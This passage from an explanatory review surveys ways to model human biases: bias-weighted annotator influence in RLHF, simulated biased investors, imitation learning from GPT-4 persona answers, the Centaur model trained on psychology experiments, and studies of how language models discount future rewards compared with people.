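Human feedback on language models raises the same questions on a large scale. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a common refinement that gives each annotator their own α. It notes that each annotator's α is still the same in every context, and that newer methods let it vary with the context or the annotator's characteristics. Other methods model what annotators believe. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites one by Gong and Zhang that infers a person's reward together with their mistaken beliefs about dynamics.

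Horter and colleagues set α separately for every comparison. A language model acts as judge and estimates the probability D that the annotator's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The program then sets

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(t − D)))

where t is a threshold and s controls how sharply α falls around it. A choice that looks unbiased gets an α near 1, and one that looks biased can get an α near 0. Because D refers to the chosen answer and not to the question, someone who answers the Linda problem correctly keeps their full influence.

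The researchers tested this on about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. They simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four, then trained a language model on those preferences.

| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
| Biased feedback, fixed α | About 1.7% |
| Biased feedback, α set for each comparison | 67.6% |

The fixed values of α ranged from 0.1 to 1, and all did about equally badly, because changing a shared α doesn't change which answer the best-fitting reward favours. If three labels favour the biased answer and one favours the correct answer, that reward favours the biased answer unless the correct label has more than three times the α of each biased label. When the simulated annotators were biased half the time, a fixed α of 1 gave 47.9 per cent correct answers and the new method gave 82.7 per cent. When they were biased five times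 out of six, the figures were 1.8 and 53.5 per cent.

This method only reduces the influence of choices that the judge rates as unreliable, whereas the models of impatience and false belief represent how a bias changes someone's choice. The method's success therefore depends on how well the judge recognises each bias. For the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85 per cent of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed α. For the four where the judge was right less than 55 per cent of the time, it rose by at most one point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse the judge's scores where they were consistently wrong.

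These questions had known correct answers, and the annotators' mistakes were simulated. With real feedback on matters of taste or value, a judge might mistake an unusual preference for a bias. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism when a language model decides which human choices to discount.

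## Copying people instead of designing a reward

An economist simulating a market of short-sighted traders may not need to know what real traders want, as long as the simulated traders behave like real ones. One way to get this behaviour without fitting a reward is to build specific biases into a learning agent. Another is imitation learning, which trains an agent to copy examples of behaviour.

### Biased investors in a simulated market

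Liu and colleagues built five biases into agents that trade one stock. An agent can buy, sell or hold once a minute during a 390-minute trading day, and its reward is the change in the value of its cash and shares. The other traders are 25 simple programs, including a market maker that always offers to both buy and sell.

Bounded rationality is the Boltzmann rule with a low α, and myopia is a low γ. Optimists and pessimists misjudge the probability of good outcomes. To model such beliefs, the researchers trained a neural network to predict how the market responds to each action, and biased agents then learned to trade using a distorted version of its predictions. The fifth bias follows prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between risks. It makes losses count 2.5 times as much as equal gains, which is a change to the reward, and replaces each probability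 p with

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

With δ = 0.65, a 5 per cent chance counts as 12 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance counts as 75 per cent.

The researchers ran each trained agent for 100 simulated days:

| Investor | Average daily profit, in cents | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,060 | 1,836 |
| Noisy, α = 1 | 1,056 | 1,928 |
| Completely random, α = 0 | 30 | 2,711 |
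| Myopic, γ = 0.8 | 576 | 1,733 |
| Completely myopic, γ = 0 | 163 | 868 |
| Prospect theory | 117 | 3,740 |
| Optimistic | 455 | 5,488 |
| Pessimistic | 174 | 562 |

The completely myopic investor earned 85 per cent less than the standard investor, while moderate noise barely reduced profit. Liu and colleagues describe the investor with γ = 0.8 as similar to the standard one, although it earned little more than half as much. The optimistic investor's average profit has a standard error of about 550 cents, so 100 days are too few to tell whether optimism lowers profits.

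In a separate test, the price rose steadily except for a temporary fall of 1 per cent. During the fall, the standard investor placed 94 buy orders for every 100 sell orders. An investor with γ = 0.1 placed only 41, selling shares that were about to recover, as people do in studies of myopic loss aversion.

Biased investors also changed the market itself. Adding ten random traders narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, because people who place buy and sell orders at random act much like market makers. But prices then followed the stock's underlying value less closely. Compared with standard traders, myopic traders widened the gap and made prices follow the underlying value more closely.

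Liu and colleagues had no records of individual investors to compare with these results, since such data are usually proprietary. Their simulations show what would follow from a given bias, but the modeller has to choose the bias and its strength. They also left out hyperbolic discounting, because approximating it would have meant training many learners at once, so their myopic investors show no preference reversals.

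### Copying a language model's answers

Coletta and colleagues, a team that includes all four authors of the investor study, wanted to avoid specifying each bias by hand. Recording real people is expensive, so they used GPT-4 to produce the examples. Their method has four steps:

1. Describe a person and a situation to GPT-4, and ask it to continue a sentence such as "Jerry decides to".
2. Record the answer as a pair (s, a), where s is the situation and a is the action. Collect ten answers for each situation.
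3. Estimate the probability h(a | s) of each action by kernel density estimation, which smooths a set of observations into a distribution.
4. Train a neural network with outputs Q(s, a) so that their softmax, n(a | s), comes close to h(a | s). The training minimises the sum of (h − n)².

The outputs are called Q-values, but the copying step never uses the Bellman equation. It only fits their softmax to the answers, so they amount to log π plus a constant for each state.

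Ten answers give only a rough estimate of a probability. The researchers also ran GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.5, which makes its most likely answers even more likely. If one word settles the choice and the model gives that word a probability of 70 per cent, it appears 84 per cent of the time at this setting. The variation in the answers therefore depends partly on the temperature and may not match the variation among people.

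### Four comparisons with people

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 10 dollars, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who cares only about money would accept any positive offer, but people often refuse offers below 3 dollars. When GPT-4 impersonated "a human called Jerry", it accepted 2 dollars in 20 per cent of its answers and 3 dollars in 90 per cent, which is close to the human pattern.

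The trained agents fit less well. At GPT-4's acceptance rates, a proposer would earn $6.30 on average by offering $3 and only $1.60 by offering $2. The trained proposer still settled on offering $2, so the trained responder apparently accepted low offers much more often than GPT-4 had.

A second Jerry, who "cares a lot about fairness", accepted 5 dollars in four answers out of ten, refused every offer from 6 to 9 dollars and always accepted 10. It is hard to see how caring about fairness would lead someone to refuse 9 dollars but accept 10. The trained agents still settled on an even split, so this odd behaviour is not visible in the headline result.

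**The marshmallow test.** GPT-4 played Janice, a young child who could have one candy now or two later. The share of answers in which she waited was:

| Age | 15-minute wait | 2-hour wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

Coletta and colleagues used the two-hour version for their main results and note that children's patience develops markedly at about age three to four. But the original experiments used a 15-minute wait, and at that delay GPT-4 was too patient and too uniform. In Kidd and colleagues' experiment, 5 of the 14 children who had good reason to trust the researcher still gave in within 15 minutes. The prompt also leaves out whether the children can see the treats, which matters a great deal. In the 1970 study that Coletta and colleagues use for comparison, about 75 per cent of children waited when the treats were out of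 sight, but most did not when they were visible.

The researchers changed the story to check whether GPT-4 was merely repeating a famous result. Janice, the character in the story, sensibly refused to wait two years for a second candy but agreed to wait two months. In a version where she disliked bitter food, she still waited two hours for a second bitter melon, hoping to trade both for something sweet.

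**Double or nothing.** Two people have bet 5 dollars, and either the winner or the loser can ask for a second bet that favours the winner. Prospect theory predicts that winners will avoid the risk and losers will take it. The human comparison here is a formula with parameters that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from people's choices in 1992, since nobody played this particular game. Applying those parameters to the combined result of both bets gives the predictions in the table:

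| Winner's chance in the second bet | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as winner, accepts | 30% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Prospect theory, winner | Declines | Declines | Declines | Accepts | Accepts |
| GPT-4 as loser, accepts | 100% | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Prospect theory, loser | Accepts | Accepts | Declines | Declines | Declines |

This is the closest match of the four, but copying is also least necessary here because a learning agent can use the existing formula directly.

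**Procrastination.** GPT-4 was asked to choose which of four days a student would write a report. The student would miss the film shown on the chosen day, and the films got better each day. GPT-4 tended to choose a later day for students with lower grades. Coletta and colleagues compare this with a study of 379 undergraduates in which those who procrastinated more tended to have lower grades. But the prompt described grades as a measure of a student's commitment to their studies, which makes the answer easy to guess. When the deadline was ten days away, GPT-4 was no longer more likely to choose the first day for students with higher grades. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 has trouble reasoning over longer periods.

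The test was meant to capture behaviour that exponential discounting cannot produce, but finishing late is not such behaviour. The researchers' own numbers put the cost of missing the four films at 1, 2, 4 and 7 and the reward for the report at 14, paid on the last day. Different students would then behave as follows:

| Student | Plan on day 1 | Writes on |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 1 | Day 1 | Day 1 |
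| Exponential, γ = 0.4 | Day 4 | Day 4 |
| Naive, β = 0.4, δ = 1 | Day 2 | Day 4 |
| Sophisticated, β = 0.4, δ = 1 | Day 2 | Day 2 |

Only the naive student changes plans, but GPT-4 named a single day for each student, so its answers cannot show whether the student had intended to write the report sooner. *Temporal discounting predicts procrastination in the real world* offers a closer human comparison than grades, because it measures people's discount rates from choices about money and relates those rates to actual procrastination.

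### What a copy can do

A policy copied from people can represent any pattern of behaviour that depends only on the information in its state description. For example, it can buy a gym membership and then not use it, without the modeller having to decide whether the cause is present bias or a false belief. In a fixed environment, a fitted reward can produce the same behaviour, so the advantage of copying there is mainly convenience.

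If the gym closes, the copy keeps buying memberships at the old rate, as an agent with the reward log π would. The researcher can ask GPT-4 what people would do now and train a new copy on its answers, which is much cheaper than recruiting people again. But the prediction then comes from GPT-4, and the new copy only reproduces it.

The method also has no principled way to choose an action in a state missing from the examples. Coletta and colleagues' network has a separate input for each state, so the connections from a missing state keep their random starting values, and the choice of action there is largely arbitrary. Small errors can lead a copy into such states. A copy with a 1 per cent chance of error at each step has a 63 per cent chance of making at least one error in 100 steps. The researchers suggest training the agent on a reward first and on the examples afterwards. The agent would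 then behave like a standard reward maximiser, the model they set out to replace, wherever examples are missing.

A copy also doesn't represent what the person wants, which an assistant would need to know. A copy of a student who writes the report on day 4 would be the same whether the student prefers to see the early films or would be grateful for a reminder on day 1.

### A model trained on psychology experiments

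GPT-4 learned about people from general text, but later work trained a language model directly on human choices. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B further trained to predict participants' responses in 160 psychology experiments. The data, written out as text, contained more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The training adjusted only added parameters, equal in number to 0.15 per cent of those in the original model.

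Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants left out of its training data. The score was the average log loss on people's responses, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for specialised psychological models. It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices in some experiments that differed from those in its training data, including one on logical reasoning.

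An earlier version of the paper, *Centaur* (2024), reports separate results for an experiment on choices between earlier and later rewards. Random guessing between two options scores 0.69.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.43 |
| Hyperbolic discounting | 0.66 |
| Llama without the extra training | 0.73 |

Llama did worse than guessing, so general knowledge about people was not enough. But the comparison with hyperbolic discounting is uneven, because the hyperbolic model used the same parameters for everyone, while Centaur was given each person's earlier answers and could infer how patient they were. Without those earlier answers, Centaur only matched the specialised models. Much of its lead therefore seems to come from adapting to the individual, which a hyperbolic model with a separate discount rate k for each person could also do.

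Predicting someone's next choice is also easier than producing a whole series of choices. Suppose a person chooses between two slot machines 100 times and switches once. The rule "repeat the last choice" predicts 98 of the last 99 choices, but if it plays alone, it never switches. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur on a similar task, in which the better machine becomes the worse one halfway through. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama did, but when it played alone, it adapted less well, and in some runs it never switched. The choices it had to predict came from a standard learning model, not from people.

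Centaur behaved unlike people in two further tests. In a task where people explore more when they have more choices left, it predicted human choices well but did not reproduce this effect when it played by itself. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like behaviour on the same task, but they compared overall scores and a measure of exploration. In a card-sorting task that was not in its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people do. These failures matter for simulating people because, once a simulation starts, the model no longer has a person's earlier choices to predict from.

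*Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?* changed the task instructions, for example to "Please choose option A", to test whether the model understands its tasks. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that the findings suggest Centaur was good at memorising patterns. Critics quoted by Science (2025) noted that Centaur recalls more digits and responds faster than any human could.

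Other objections concern what Centaur explains. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that it leads towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that two systems can give the same answers through different processes. As Namazova and colleagues point out, a simulator can be useful without explaining anything, as long as its behaviour is realistic. The process matters more when the simulator is used in new conditions, because two processes that produce the same behaviour on the old tasks may produce different behaviour on new ones.

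### Language models choosing between now and later

*Utility Engineering* (2025) asked GPT-4o to choose between 1,000 dollars now and various sums one to 60 months later. A hyperbola fitted its choices closely, and fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. This resembles human discounting, but the models may have learned the pattern from textbooks. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model that had to explain its choice replied that it had simulated a typical human pattern based on behavioural economics.

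The right shape does not guarantee the right amount of impatience. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave several models a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later, and compared the results with published human data:

| Respondent | k per day | Delay that halves a reward's value |
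|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 625 days |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 days |
| Qwen3-8B impersonating a heroin patient | 0.0025 | 400 days |
| Qwen3-4B impersonating a heroin patient | 0.0041 | 244 days |
| People in the comparison group | 0.013 | 77 days |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | 40 days |

Impersonating a heroin patient made the Qwen models more impatient, as it should, but they remained far more patient than ordinary people. The effect was fragile. When Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning first, it often treated waiting as part of the patient's recovery and chose the later payment in 22 of the 27 questions. Writing out its reasoning made Qwen3-4B more impatient instead. Without any special persona, it chose 31 dollars today over 620 dollars in a week, which implies a k above 2.7 per day, about a thousand times the value from its questionnaire.

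Sometimes a model's reasoning supported one payment but its answer was the other. This is a reason to distrust models' explanations of their choices, including the one based on behavioural economics.

Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B are small models, and stronger ones make fewer obvious mistakes. In another test by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, which covered 30 models, only leading models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude almost always chose an investment that would pay out before a stated deadline. But sound reasoning does not make a model behave like a human. The Claude and Gemini models discounted at about an eighth of the human rate. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that in most of the models it tested, including several reasoning models, willingness to wait did not vary in an orderly way with the delay and the extra money on offer.

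Many of these tests measure what a model chooses by default, which may differ from what it would predict about people. *EconEvals* (2025), for example, has models choose on behalf of a user. A model that chooses patiently for users could still predict accurately how impatient they are. The impersonation results, which are among the least encouraging, are more relevant to Coletta and colleagues' method.

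Reproducing the differences between people is harder than reproducing their average behaviour. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes using models like Centaur to simulate particular kinds of participant, such as a 30-year-old with strong obsessive-compulsive traits, and adds that researchers must keep checking the results against new human data. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that their training data largely leave out individual differences and are heavily skewed towards people from rich Western countries.

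*Similar aggregate but divergent disaggregate responses in human and AI* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared people with two language models, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Qwen3-Max, in a repeated choice between standard and slow delivery. Rewards and penalties moved both people and models towards slow delivery, and the totals looked alike, but the responses differed when broken down. Such differences can change what a simulation predicts. If every household saves 10 per cent of its income, total savings can be the same as when half save 20 per cent and half save nothing, but in the second case some families have no savings in an emergency.
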